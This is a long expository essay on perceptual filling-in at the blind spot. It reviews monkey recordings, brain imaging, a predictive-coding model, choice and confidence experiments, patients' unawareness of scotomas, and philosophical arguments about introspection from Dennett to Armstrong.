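Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in V1, an area at the back of the head. V1 is laid out like a map, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring directions in space. A cell's receptive field is the region of space in which a stimulus can make it fire. On each side of the brain, one patch of the map corresponds to the blind spot of the opposite eye and gets direct signals only from the eye on its own side. In humans the patch is an oval of about 50 square millimetres. Researchers can cover the eye that supplies the patch and show stimuli to the other eye, which is blind there. If cells in the patch still respond, the signal must have reached them by some route inside the brain.

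In 1992 Mario Fiorani and colleagues recorded from brain cells in anaesthetised monkeys, in work that Churchland and Ramachandran cited. Pessoa and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of the cells responded to stimuli shown across the blind spot. Some of these, which Fiorani's group called completion neurons, fired when a bar longer than the blind spot swept over it, but fired weakly or not at all when the bar stayed on one side.

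Fiorani's group had mapped the receptive fields by hand, so the laboratory later repeated the work with automatic methods. Azzi, Gattass and colleagues (2015), in *Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1*, recorded from four anaesthetised capuchin monkeys. Stimuli that lay entirely inside the blind spot produced no response in the patch, but cells there did respond to a thin white bar, 30° long, that moved across the blind spot in eight directions. The researchers used the timing of each cell's firing to locate its receptive field, and found that the fields formed an orderly map inside the blind spot, much like the map elsewhere in V1. On average these receptive fields were larger than those outside, but the cells were just as selective for the angle of the bar and the direction of its movement.

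Masayuki Matsumoto and Hidehiko Komatsu (2005) studied when the extra response begins. Raman and Sarkar (2015) describe the experiment in *Predictive coding*. One end of a bar stayed fixed on one side of the blind spot while the other end moved towards the far side. While the moving end was inside the blind spot, cells in the deep layers of the patch gave a low, steady response, which fits the short, unchanging bar a person would see. The response rose sharply once the end came out on the far side, at the point where the bar would come to look long and unbroken.

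These cells had receptive fields that reached beyond the blind spot, so they received input from both sides of it. Their response to the long bar was larger than the sum of their responses to each side alone. They were therefore responding to the combination rather than just adding the two inputs, in a way that resembles joining the two halves.

How the signal reaches these cells remains unsettled. Weil and Rees report that in Matsumoto and Komatsu's study, the cells responded 12 milliseconds later to the eye with the blind spot than to the other eye. The delay did not grow when the stimulus lay further out, although it should have if the signal had to travel sideways through V1. This suggests that the signal goes forward to the next area, V2, and comes back. Weil and Rees nevertheless think that sideways spread within V1 probably plays a part.

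### Human brain imaging

Weil and Rees describe what each theory predicts. If the brain merely ignores the gap or labels it, early visual areas such as V1 should show no activity laid out to match the filled-in region, though higher areas may respond. If the brain fills the region in with signals of its own, the early areas should show that activity. The monkey recordings support the second prediction, while brain imaging in humans has mostly supported the first.

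*Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot* describes an imaging study of nine people. Each lay in a scanner with one eye covered while a flickering bar 1.3° wide moved in eight directions through a circle centred on the blind spot. The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of the cells. When people used the eye that sees the whole circle, the responses in V1 covered all of it. When they used the eye whose blind spot lay in the circle, the study found no response in the part of V1 that corresponds to the gap. But none of the nine reported that the bar split in two as it passed through.

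This comparison is weak, however, because nobody measured how complete the bar looked. *Extrastriate activity reflects the absence of local retinal input* (2023) goes further by reporting brain activity recorded while people perceived filling-in.

In a 2023 study, activity in the early visual areas reflected only the lack of input, but higher areas responded more strongly to stimuli in the eye with the blind spot. The researchers suggest that filling-in need not be an active process, and that later stages of vision may combine their inputs in a way that discounts the missing ones. This is close to the view Dennett held three decades earlier.

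The disagreement with the monkey data may be due to differences in method. The Auckland scans, which covered seven of the nine people, recorded blocks of tissue 2.3 mm wide, so only nine or ten blocks cover the whole patch, and each pools many cells. If only a fifth of the cells respond, their contribution might be lost. However, Weil and Rees note that this kind of imaging is more sensitive to signals arriving in an area than to signals leaving it, so feedback from V2 should be detectable. The Rio experiments also used anaesthetised monkeys and showed them long, thin bars.

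### A model in which the guess stands

Raman and Sarkar tried to reproduce the monkey recordings in a computer model based on predictive coding. In this theory of vision, each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level sends back only the error. Their network had an input level, a level standing for V1 and a level standing for V2. It learned from small patches of six photographs of natural scenes. The activity *r* of the units in V1 changes according to this rule:

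dr/dt = (k/σ²) Uᵀ(I − Ur) + (k/σ_td²)(r_td − r) − (k/2) g′(r)

*I* is the input and *Ur* is the units' prediction of it, so the first term adjusts the units' activity when that prediction is wrong. The second term pulls their activity towards *r_td*, the activity that V2 predicts for them. The third keeps most units inactive. The σ terms set the weight of each kind of error, and *k* sets how fast the activity changes.

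After training, Raman and Sarkar made a blind spot by cutting the error signals from the middle 8 × 8 pixels of a 30 × 30 pixel input. If the first term vanished completely, the units would come to rest where

r_td − r = (σ_td²/2) g′(r)

so their activity would settle near whatever V2 predicts. In the actual model the central group of units covered 12 × 12 pixels and still received corrections from a narrow rim. V2 had learned from the photographs that bars tend to be long. When a bar ended inside the blind spot, the units responded weakly. When it came out on the other side, their activity jumped almost to the level of an intact network. Two bar segments on opposite sides also joined up if they were in line or nearly so, but not if they were clearly out of line.

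The model matches the monkey data well, but it deals only with bars, not plain colour. Raman and Sarkar also cite a rival model that reproduces the jump with signals that carry the match between prediction and input instead of the error. So we cannot tell from the recordings which mechanism the brain uses.

The model shows that the two sides of the debate can both be partly right. The prediction from V2 survives because no error signal arrives to correct it, which is very like Dennett's ignored absence. But the V1 units then take on nearly the activity they would have if the bar were there, which is neural filling-in. Raman and Sarkar turned that activity back into a picture so that they could inspect it, but nothing inside the network looks at one.

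### Filling-in without an inner screen

Pessoa and colleagues argued in 1998 that neural filling-in happens in some cases, and that it implies neither an inner screen nor a match in form between brain activity and experience.

Some of their best evidence comes from ordinary vision. In an experiment by Michael Paradiso and Ken Nakayama (1991), a bright disk flashed for 16 milliseconds, and a pattern of thin lines followed. If the lines came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disk, the middle of the disk looked much darker. If they came later, they had little effect. The further the lines were from the edge of the disk, the later they had to appear to darken it most. One would expect this if brightness spreads inwards from the edge, at 110° to 150° per second, and new contours block it. Dennett had said that this sort of result would impress him, though the experiment tested brightness, not colour.

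Peter De Weerd and colleagues (1995) found something similar with an artificial scotoma, a hole in a textured screen that they showed to people and two awake monkeys. The larger the hole, from 1° to 12.8° across, the longer people took to see it fill in. In the monkeys, cells in V2 and V3 with receptive fields inside the hole responded weakly at first, but over several seconds their response rose nearly to the level produced by a screen without a hole. The time this took varied with the time people needed to see the hole fill in.

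At the blind spot itself, the behavioural evidence is mixed. Ikuya Murakami found that filled-in motion in one eye produces a motion aftereffect in the other eye. This meets Dennett's test, because something in the brain must have adapted to motion at that place. But Cumming and Friend (1980) found that when people looked at stripes that seemed to continue through the blind spot, the completed part added nothing to the usual aftereffect, in which upright lines look tilted. Pessoa and colleagues reply that the completion may happen at a later stage than the aftereffect.

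None of this requires what they call analytic isomorphism, the doctrine that explaining an experience requires finding a final stage in the brain where the activity has the same form as the experience. In one illusion, two rectangles have the same brightness except for a narrow change at their shared border, yet one looks brighter all over. Floyd Ratliff and Lawrence Sirovich argued in 1978 that the only relevant activity might be near the border, since logic doesn't require any cells to be more active across the whole brighter-looking side, though that is a natural inference. Pessoa and colleagues agree, and they doubt that there is a final stage, because the visual areas send signals in both directions. Experiments will have to settle whether cells fill in the rectangle.

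So they fault scientists who infer filling-in from how things look. They also fault Dennett for calling the idea of filling-in a "dead giveaway" of belief in the inner theatre, since someone could hold that idea because of the recordings. And they accuse him of relying on the doctrine himself. Dennett wrote that consciousness is strikingly discontinuous and only apparently continuous. If he concluded this because the brain processes have gaps, he is assuming that experience must share the form of the processes behind it.

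That remark faces a further difficulty. Dennett holds that there is no difference between something really seeming pink to a person and her judging that it seems pink. If so, when she judges that the paper seems continuous, it does seem continuous to her, and it is hard to see what discontinuity in her consciousness she could have missed. He can say that her brain processes have gaps, but she made no claim about those processes.

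Pessoa and colleagues think that such a person is talking about the page. When the dot vanishes, it seems to her that a black spot on the paper has gone and white paper is there instead. It does not seem to her that her brain has completed a picture or jumped to a conclusion, so discovering that it had done either would not show that she was wrong about how things seemed.

### From signals to reports

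The evidence favours neural filling-in for brightness, for textures that fade under a steady gaze and, at least in monkeys, for bars at the blind spot. The finding on bars counts against Dennett's claim that the area is "simply neglected". Whether the brain fills in a plain white or coloured surface at the human blind spot is still an open question, as Dennett left it. None of these results affects his point that a uniform appearance does not require a uniform representation.

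If future experiments found filled-in signals in every human V1, that would help explain why people say "no gap", because the parts of the brain that produce the report would receive much the same signals as if the whole sheet had been visible. It would not establish that people are right about their experience. The cells in the Rio experiments responded while the monkeys were under anaesthesia and presumably saw nothing. Weil and Rees also cite recordings in which V1 cells in monkeys respond to a bar that seems to continue behind a square. People looking at such a display say that the bar is whole, but not that they can see the hidden part. A signal for the missing stretch can therefore occur whether people say they see that stretch or only take it to be there.

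Finding no such signal would not refute the report either, since one label, or nothing at all, might be enough for the paper to look white. To infer experience from brain activity, or brain activity from experience, a researcher needs a linking proposition, which states which neural states go with which perceptual states. Researchers usually test one in humans by recording brain activity and asking people what they see.

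## Choosing a filled-in pattern over one that is seen

Someone who says that a pattern runs unbroken through her blind spot may still doubt the part that falls there. To find out how far people rely on this filled-in part, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, asked people to choose between two striped patches that looked alike, one covering a blind spot and one in full view. (A percept is what a person perceives, and a veridical one is accurate.) On average, people favoured the patch that covered the blind spot.

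### Two patches and a hidden middle

Each patch was a disk, 9.6° wide, of light and dark stripes. Some patches had an inset in the middle, 2.4° across, where the stripes ran at right angles to the rest. One patch appeared on each side of a central cross, as far out as the blind spots, and participants pressed a button to say which patch had no inset.

To centre the patches, the experimenters had each person move a flickering disk around the screen and enlarge it until it just filled the blind spot. The blind spots were about 4.9° across, enough to hide the whole inset with more than a degree to spare on every side. A rim of stripes over 2° wide remained visible around the blind spot.

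Participants wore shutter glasses, which darken one lens at a time in step with the screen, so that each image reaches only one eye. The experimenters could send the right-hand patch to the right eye, where it fell on the blind spot, or to the left eye, which sees that area normally. Either way, participants saw a patch on the right. People generally cannot tell which eye an image came from, so knowing about their blind spots did not help them tell which patch fell on one.

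In the critical trials, both patches were shown to the same eye and both looked plain. The patch in full view almost certainly was plain, since people answered correctly in 98.8 per cent of trials with a visible inset. But a patch on the blind spot looks plain whether or not it has an inset, and some of these patches did have one, so the best strategy was always to choose the patch in full view. Ehinger and colleagues expected people to do this if they had any sense of where the patches lay, and to choose each patch equally often if they had none.

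### Five experiments

The table shows how many percentage points a patch gained by lying on the blind spot, or elsewhere in the outer half of the eye's field, instead of on the nose side. A gain of 15 points means that people chose it about 65 times in 100 instead of 50, apart from any general preference for left or right. The brackets hold 95 per cent credible intervals, which have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

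| Experiment | People | Task | On the blind spot | Elsewhere in the outer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Find the plain patch | +15.0 (8.5 to 21.1) | not tested |
| 2 | 27 | Find the plain patch | +12.5 (7.4 to 17.5) | above: +6.6 (0.8 to 12.3) |
| 3 | 24 | Find the plain patch | +13.2 (6.5 to 19.6) | nearer the gaze: +2.9 (−1.1 to 6.7); further out: +4.8 (0.6 to 8.9) |
| 4 | 25 | Find the inset | −7.7 (−13.7 to −1.6) | not tested |
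| 5 | 24 of the same 25 | Find the plain patch | +14.5 (7.6 to 21.1) | above: +5.8 (−1.3 to 13.0) |

Across the four experiments with the original task, the gain on the blind spot was 13.8 points (10.8 to 16.8). That is 9.4 points (6.3 to 12.5) more than at the other outer positions.

The control positions matter because people might prefer any patch in the outer half of each eye's field. The retina that serves this half has more receptors and resolves finer detail. People did prefer patches there, but by much less than on the blind spot. The evidence for this difference is a little weaker in the second experiment than its interval suggests, because Ehinger and colleagues had planned for 18 people and added nine more after finding the comparison between positions inconclusive. Adding people until a difference appears makes a chance result more likely. They disclosed the addition, and the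 difference appeared again in the third and fifth experiments.

The journal's reviewers found the result so surprising that they asked for a fourth experiment with the question reversed. When people were asked to find an inset, they avoided the blind spot. If they had merely preferred that location or the button on that side, they would still have chosen it. Avoiding it was again the wrong strategy, because a patch that looks plain can hide an inset only if it lies on the blind spot.

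The reviewers also suggested that people might be matching probabilities, or guessing according to how often they had met each outcome. People never see an inset in the blind spot, so they could learn that patches there are plain. This would also explain the reversal in the fourth experiment. To test this, Ehinger and colleagues never showed a visible inset in the outer position above the blind spot in the fifth experiment, so patches there always looked plain too. If people were matching probabilities, their preference for the position above should have grown, but it was 5.8 points, compared with 6.6 when insets did appear there.

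The control is not perfect, because the same people had just finished the fourth experiment and had had longer to learn the rule for the blind spot. Still, if they were learning such rules at all, some of that learning should have shown at the other position.

The reviewers also suggested the gambler's fallacy as an explanation, the belief that an outcome that has not happened for a while is due. Ehinger and colleagues replied that someone with this belief would expect an inset on the blind spot sooner or later and choose the other patch as the plain one, but people did the opposite.

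The screening test may also have biased the sample. It asked recruits whether a single patch had an inset, and 56 of the 175 failed. The correct answer for an inset hidden in the blind spot was "no inset", so the test would have excluded anyone who suspected a hidden inset there and reported one. The reviewers feared that the test had also trained people to call such patches plain, but participants received no feedback. Most of those who failed had also reported insets on plain patches, so they seem more likely to have been inattentive than suspicious.

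### What "more real" could mean

The paper's title claims more than the participants' choices show. The researchers didn't ask participants which patch looked more real or how sure they were. Participants had to press one of two buttons, and someone who felt she was guessing could have produced the same data. When the researchers pooled the four experiments that used the original task, they did find that participants chose the blind-spot patch about 10 milliseconds faster. But only the first experiment showed a clear difference on its own, and the researchers had not planned this analysis.

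People may choose the filled-in patch because it is a cleaner example of stripes. Ehinger and colleagues suggest something like this in terms of predictive coding, the theory behind Raman and Sarkar's model. No light arrives from the blind spot to contradict the prediction, so the filled-in middle may be less noisy than a middle seen 16° from the centre of gaze. The reviewers thought the theory fitted these results poorly, and Ehinger and colleagues call the explanation "vague and speculative" in the published paper. It also works only if every departure from perfect stripes counts against a patch. Otherwise, noise would make the fully visible patch look better as often as worse.

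"Cleaner" need not mean more vivid. When the two eyes receive different pictures that compete, a filled-in pattern competes less strongly. The stripes in these patches were also stationary, and Maus and Whitney's stripe counts suggested that stationary stripes leave a smooth stretch at the blind spot. A participant who saw a faint blur in the middle of one patch could correctly report no crossed stripes there, and choose that patch because it had the least sign of an inset. Her choice would not show that she trusted an inference over her eyes.

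Differences in the retina are a less likely explanation for the preference. People judge fine alignment better around the blind spot than at the same distance from the center of gaze on the nose side, so the rim of stripes there might produce a stronger signal. But the patch on the nose side falls on the part of the retina that corresponds to the other eye's blind spot, where sensitivity is also raised. If retinal differences explained the preference, it should have been smallest at the blind spot, but it was largest there.

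### The blind centre of the eye at night

The middle of the fovea has no rods, so in near darkness, when cones stop working, everyone has a scotoma at the point of gaze. Gloriani and Schütz (2019), in *Humans Trust Central Vision More Than Peripheral Vision Even in the Dark*, used this scotoma in a similar test. Twenty-two people saw two striped patches one after the other. Half were asked which was unbroken, and half which was broken. The middle of each patch was 0.7° across, small enough to fall entirely inside the scotoma.

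In one condition, a patch with a crossed middle appeared at the centre of gaze and an unbroken one appeared 8° out. People took the central patch for the unbroken one in 68.1 per cent of trials. This mistake is clearer than the one in the blind-spot experiments, because people could see the unbroken patch properly.

Gloriani and Schütz found the same preference for central vision in daylight, when central vision is reliable. With two plain patches, people favoured the central one over the one at 8° in 90.9 per cent of trials in the light and 78.4 per cent in the dark. Part of the effect at night may therefore be a daytime habit that people do not adjust. That habit cannot explain the preference for the blind spot, because in that case both patches were equally far from the centre of gaze.

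Men and Schütz (2026), in *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, separated how a patch looked from how sure people were. Eighteen people judged each of two patches and then said which answer they were more confident in. When only rods could detect the stripes, people judged central patches correctly 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and patches 8° out correctly 92 per cent of the time. But when the outer patch was plain, they were more confident about it in only 31 to 38 per cent of trials. When it had a visible inset, they had no clear preference.

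Men and Schütz offer another explanation, which might also apply to the blind spot. People tend to feel surer of answers they give consistently, and participants called the central patch unbroken almost every time, whatever was in its middle. Their confidence could therefore reflect this consistency rather than any special trust in filled-in material.

### Eye movements and visible gaps

When a search turns up nothing, people do not seem to look first at the blind spot, where the target could be hidden. Baykan and Schütz (2025), in *Eye movements do not preferentially test inferences in the blind spot*, asked 31 people to find a small tilted grating in one of two disks of visual noise, look at it and report its tilt. In some trials only one eye saw the display and the grating lay in its blind spot, so neither disk seemed to contain a grating. The first eye movement went to the blind-spot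 side in 50 per cent of those trials, as chance would predict. People reported the tilt correctly 96 per cent of the time when they looked at the hidden grating, but 59 per cent when they looked at the other disk.

In a second experiment, the hidden grating stayed on the same side for a whole block of trials, and 29 people learned to look there first 69 per cent of the time. They could allow for the gap once they had learned from experience where the target would be, but the display's appearance had not prompted them to.

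These results also limit what the patch experiments show. Someone who trusted the filled-in disk more than the visible one should have searched the visible one first, and people did not do that either. People showed no caution about the blind spot in either kind of experiment, but they have preferred what fills it only when choosing between patches.

People do become cautious when they can see that something is missing. In *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026) showed 55 people short lines that were complete, had the middle cut out, or had the middle covered by a white disk. The fourth kind was an illusory line, drawn in the background colour across two black disks. Participants judged whether the middle of each line ran the same way as its ends, then chose the judgement they were surer of. They preferred their judgement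 of the complete line about nine times out of ten, and had no preference among the other three.

The illusory lines gave the most informative result. People said that the middle continued the line in 82 per cent of trials, against 34 per cent for the bare gap, but they were no more confident about it. So something can look complete without people trusting it as if it were. This is one reason not to treat people's choices at the blind spot as a measure of how solid the stripes looked there.

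Durgin and colleagues showed that people complete much the same patterns at the blind spot and behind a thumb. But people can see the thumb, whereas they can't see the edge of the blind spot, and Baykan and colleagues conclude that confidence depends on whether people are aware of the gap. Their earlier experiment on hearing offers a parallel, since listeners were as confident about a tone that only seemed to continue through a burst of noise as about one that really did. No single experiment has yet used the same patterns to compare confidence at the blind spot with confidence behind a visible cover.

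### A record that does not reach the choice

There is some evidence that the brain keeps track of the difference between a filled-in pattern and one that is seen. Ehinger, König and Ossandón (2015), in *Predictions of visual content across eye movements*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while people moved their eyes to a patch that had been shown to one eye either inside or outside its blind spot. Sometimes the display changed the patch during the movement. The change produced an early response, within 250 milliseconds, and a later one. The early response was the same in both cases, but the later one was smaller when the original patch had been in the blind spot.

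The researchers took this to mean that early vision treats a filled-in pattern like any other, while later stages rely on it less and so show a weaker surprise response when it turns out to be wrong. Fifteen of the 24 people in the first choice experiment had also been in the EEG study, and the group as a whole still preferred the filled-in patch.

Ehinger and colleagues argue that people must have some implicit information about which patch is on the blind spot, because otherwise they could not prefer either one. But if the filled-in patch merely looks cleaner, people could prefer it without any information about its source. The EEG result is better evidence that the brain keeps this information. If it is right, the brain still distinguishes the two patches a quarter of a second after the swap, but this does not make people choose more carefully.

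People who trust the filled-in patch are therefore wrong about their visual abilities, because they think they have checked a place they could not see. Their confidence doesn't show whether the eye detected light from that place. But they may still be right that the patch looks plain to them.

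## Gaps in vision that patients do not notice

The blind spot is easy to overlook for at least two reasons. It has been there since birth, and with both eyes open the other eye covers it. Gaps caused by disease or injury appear later and often affect the same region in both eyes, so neither eye can make up for the other. Yet most patients do not notice them, at least at first. Dennett explained our indifference to the blind spot partly by the brain never having received signals from there. That cannot explain why patients overlook a new gap, because their brains did receive signals from the lost region.

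Textbooks and health websites usually illustrate scotomas that patients do not notice as black patches on a photograph. Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023) point out in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I* that this confuses patients, who know they do not see black patches.

### Which picture looks like your vision?

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and often spares central vision until late, so patients may read small print while their measured visual field shrinks. In *How Does Glaucoma Look?*, Crabb, Smith and colleagues (2013) showed six versions of one outdoor photograph to fifty patients with glaucoma in both eyes and good central vision. The patients had to choose the version closest to how they saw. One version was unaltered. Two showed the scene through a tunnel with black or blurred edges, and two had black or blurred patches. In the last, software had removed parts of the scene and continued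 the background over them.

Of the 50 people, 27 chose the picture with blurred patches, eight the one with missing parts and two the one with a blurred tunnel. Nobody chose the black patches or the black tunnel. The other 13 (26 per cent) chose the untouched photograph and were unaware of any loss. These 13 tended to have milder damage, but people with similar damage often chose different pictures.

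Of the fifty patients, 21 chose a picture with no visible flaw, though eight of those 21 knew that things went missing. The majority did say that something looked wrong, but how it looked to them is less certain because their words do not match their choices. More patients chose blurred pictures than pictures with missing parts, yet when they described their vision freely, ten used the word "missing" and six used "blur". They were also looking at the photographs with the eyes they were trying to describe. A patient can look straight at a blurred patch in a photograph, but her own scotoma moves whenever her eyes do, so choosing a blurred picture may mean little more than that she can't make things out in that area.

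Macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina, so the scotoma, or blind area, tends to lie where the person is trying to look. In *Patient Awareness Of Binocular Central Scotomas In AMD*, Fletcher, Schuchard and Walker describe 153 patients who came to a clinic for people with poor sight. Before any testing, the staff asked the patients whether they could see blind spots in their vision, and whether anything had made them think they had any. The staff tested them by flashing spots of laser light on white paper while they kept both eyes open.

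The test found scotomas at or near the point of gaze in 134 patients. Of these, 75 were completely unaware of the gap. They knew their sight was bad, but they saw no hole and could not remember anything disappearing. Some of them had scotomas 30° wide, about the length of a sheet of typing paper held at 57 cm. The other 59 reported things vanishing, most often letters on a page. One patient was trying to step on a cockroach when it ran into the blind area, and had to wait for it to come out. Patients with larger scotomas were not more likely to notice them. On a reading test, patients with some awareness of the gap misread 3.3 of every 16 words or letters, compared with 5.4 for the unaware and 1.0 for patients without a scotoma. Fletcher and colleagues hope teaching patients about the gap will help them read, but the comparison cannot show whether awareness improves reading or better readers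 notice the gap sooner.

Patients with the slower, "dry" form of the disease also describe blur and missing parts. Taylor, Edwards and colleagues (2018) interviewed 29 of them for *Seeing it differently*. Thirteen mentioned blur, ten said something was missing and seven mentioned distortion. Of the 21 who commented on a picture commonly used to illustrate the disease, 16 rejected it outright.

### Why looking around does not reveal the gap

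Peli and colleagues use spectacles to explain why patients do not notice such gaps. A strong magnifying lens enlarges the middle of the view and so hides a ring of the scene around its edge. Perimetry shows a ring-shaped scotoma there, but the wearer sees no ring, because the magnified scene meets the ordinary scene outside the lens. Occasionally an object appears suddenly from the hidden ring and startles her.

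Some researchers suggest that in many scotomas, the missing part of the scene drops out, nothing replaces it, and the surroundings close up. Their clearest example is an unusual case in which damage where the two optic nerves cross removes the outer half of each eye's field. If one eye also turns inwards, a vertical strip of the scene is visible to neither eye. These patients report that the two sides of the scene meet with no black stripe between them, and that a face in front of them looks too narrow.

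For other scotomas, the idea that the surroundings close up over the gap is still a hypothesis, related to the "collapse" that Helmholtz suggested for the blind spot. The more usual idea is that the surroundings spread inwards. Weil and Rees class retinal scotomas with the blind spot, as gaps that fill in at once whatever the pattern. If the surroundings closed up instead, a wallpapered wall might look unbroken but the wrong width, and patients' complaints of distortion give that idea some support.

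Eye movements are less helpful for noticing these gaps than one might expect. Peli and colleagues list several reasons. Vision is coarse away from the centre of gaze, and blur during each saccade masks changes in what the patient sees. People are also used to seeing things disappear, since nearer objects keep hiding farther ones as they walk.

### Half the view gone

A stroke in the visual cortex on one side of the brain can cause hemianopia, the loss of the same half of the measured visual field in both eyes. Haun, Monai and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, write that in the first hours and days patients generally have no direct awareness of a cortical scotoma, even one this large, and come to understand it later through trouble in daily life.

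Patients can still overlook a gap in their vision after they learn about it. Hazelton, Pollock and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of the effect of visual field loss*, interviewed twelve stroke survivors in Scotland at least six months after the stroke. The survivors knew about their loss, often because hospital staff had explained it, but they still took what they saw for the whole scene. One was reading a paragraph that made no sense, and worked out that the lines continued past where they had seemed to end. Another saw no play in a televised match and reasoned that it must be happening further over. "You assume it's right," said a third, about crossing a busy car park. "And it's not, it's nonsense". The twelve came through rehabilitation centres, which probably see fewer of the people who cope well. But their accounts show that someone can know about a gap in her vision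 without any change in how the scene looks to her.

Researchers disagree about how often patients are unaware of gaps in their vision. Howard and Rowe (2018), in *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, found figures of 62, 19 and 16 per cent in three studies. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*, a review, describes unawareness as rare in hemianopia, in contrast to complete cortical blindness. Some of the variation may come from timing, since patients may discover the loss within days, for example by walking into a door. One of the studies that Howard and Rowe cite, by Gastone Celesia and colleagues, attributed most unawareness to a failure to discover the loss, and only occasionally to severe mental impairment or to neglect, a disorder in which patients do not attend to one side.

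If patients have to discover the loss, some should take longer to do so than others. Klingbeil, Mühlig and colleagues (2024), in *Undoubtedly unaware of homonymous hemianopia*, tested 29 patients in hospital after a first stroke. Twelve were unaware of their vision loss, all of them with damage on the right side of the brain. The patients heard riddles with five clues each, and after every clue they guessed the answer and rated their confidence. After the first two clues, which gave little information, the unaware patients were more confident in their guesses than the aware patients or healthy people of the same age. The two patient groups did not differ significantly in memory or general mental ability. This small study is only tentative evidence that some people stay unaware because they settle on an answer too quickly, which has little to do with how things look to them.

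### Gaps that people see

Patients readily notice some gaps in vision. In the visual disturbance that often precedes a migraine, a small patch near the centre of gaze blurs or vanishes and then grows over about twenty minutes, usually with a shimmering zigzag edge. People report it without being tested, and the first attack can be frightening.

People can notice the shimmer of a migraine aura without noticing the blind area that comes with it. The psychologist Karl Lashley, who had these auras himself, wrote in 1941 that when he glanced to one side of a friend's face, the friend's head disappeared. He could still see the shoulders and necktie, and the stripes of the wallpaper behind seemed to run straight down to the tie.

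Damage to the eye can also produce a visible gap. Denniss and Astle (2018), in *Modified images reflecting effects of age-related macular degeneration*, altered pictures until they resembled what patients saw with the affected eye. For five patients, the pictures needed distortion, blur or lower contrast. One patient, with advanced disease, saw a solid patch much like the one in the public leaflets. Two of Fletcher and colleagues' patients saw a dark area just after waking that disappeared as soon as they moved about or switched on a light.

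These exceptions make the ordinary denials easier to believe. Patients who do see a dark patch describe it in much the same words as anyone else would. So when nearly all the others say they don't see one, they are unlikely to be seeing it but lacking the words or the nerve to mention it.

### The headless woman

An old stage trick makes a person look headless, as Lashley's friend did to him. A woman sits in front of a black background with a black cloth over her head. The audience cannot see her head, and she appears to have none.

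The Australian philosopher David Armstrong analysed the trick in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968). The spectators do not see that the woman has a head, and so they come to think that they see that she does not have a head. The two statements differ only in where the "not" falls, but the first is true and the second is false.

The patients make the same mistake. They go from "I don't see any more words on this line" to "I see that the line ends here," and from "I don't see a gap in my vision" to "I see that my vision has no gap."

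People often have good reason to conclude that something is absent when they do not see it. On a well-lit stage an uncovered head would be visible, so not seeing one is good evidence that it is absent. A man with sixty years of full sight has had equally good reason to trust a view in which he notices nothing missing. His stroke changed the conditions without his noticing. When people can tell that conditions are bad, they are more cautious. In a dark room, for example, nobody claims to see that there is no furniture.

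So far the slip leads only to mistakes about the world and about one's abilities. To make a mistake about experience, patients must also infer "my experience has no gap" from "I notice no gap in my experience." That inference is safe only if they would notice a gap in their experience. Someone who thinks that patients have no experience at all in the blind region will deny that they would, and the patients' reports cannot show that this view is wrong.

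Armstrong himself applied the idea to introspection, in defence of materialism, the view that the mind is physical. His opponents argued that our mental processes do not appear to be brain processes when we attend to them, so a materialist would have to admit that introspection involves an illusion. Armstrong accepted this. He explained the illusion by saying that introspection does not make us aware that a pain is a brain process, and we slide into thinking that it makes us aware that a pain is *not* one. He argued that we should expect this if materialism is true.

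One reply, *Headlessness without Illusions* (2020), keeps the diagnosis but gives up most of the illusion. It defends a weak, "quasi-Armstrongian" position on which experience is entirely real but introspection is opaque, meaning that it does not reveal the nature of experience. On this view, introspection leaves open whether pains are non-physical. A patient could likewise say that attending to how things look does not settle whether her visual experience has a hole in it.

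Another reply is that Armstrong's diagnosis suits only reports that something is absent. But people say that the paper looks white where the dot vanished, and Lashley saw stripes where the head should have been. Moving a "not" can't produce these positive descriptions, so they need a different explanation even if they are false. The diagnosis fits hemianopia better, because patients with it tend to describe no colour or pattern on the blind side, and some liken it to the space behind the head.

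### Denying blindness

A few patients with damage to the visual cortex on both sides cannot see at all but insist that they can. Neurologists call this Anton's syndrome, after Gabriel Anton, who described such denials in the late nineteenth century. Patients may describe the room or the doctor's clothes incorrectly, walk into furniture, and blame the light or their glasses.

Blind patients who believe they can see are certainly wrong about their abilities, and often about what is in the room. It is harder to say whether they are also wrong about their experience. They might have no visual experience and sincerely describe one anyway, as some people with memory loss invent a past. In that case they misreport their experience about as badly as anyone could. Or they might have visual images and mistake them for sight. Georg Goldenberg and colleagues proposed this in 1995 for a woman who had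 lost almost all of her primary visual cortex but could still form images, and who claimed to see things that she was touching or hearing. If they were right, her reports of how things looked to her could be true, and her mistake was about where the images came from.

A test of imagery can make the second explanation more likely, but it cannot show that the patient had a mental image when they spoke. An explanation that fits one patient may not fit others, since patients may deny blindness for different reasons.

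### When "I see nothing" is the report in doubt

Blindsight raises the opposite worry, that patients may deny seeing something that they do see, if only faintly. Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost were the first to show that people with damage to the visual cortex could locate targets in their blind region when asked to guess, even though they said they saw nothing there. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* recounts this history and presents it as evidence that the visual system can register things without conscious experience.

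The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is very poor conscious vision, and that patients deny it because they are cautious about what they count as seeing. His argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how much evidence they need before they say "yes".

Suppose that a flash raises some internal signal by one unit on average, and that the signal also varies at random with a standard deviation of one unit. A patient says "yes" only when the signal is so strong that it would occur without a flash once in a hundred trials. She will report about 9 per cent of the flashes. If the experimenter instead asks which of two moments contained the flash, she only has to compare the two signals, and she will be right about 76 per cent of the time. It looks like blindsight, yet the same signal lies behind both answers. (The arithmetic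 leaves open whether so weak a signal comes with any experience.)

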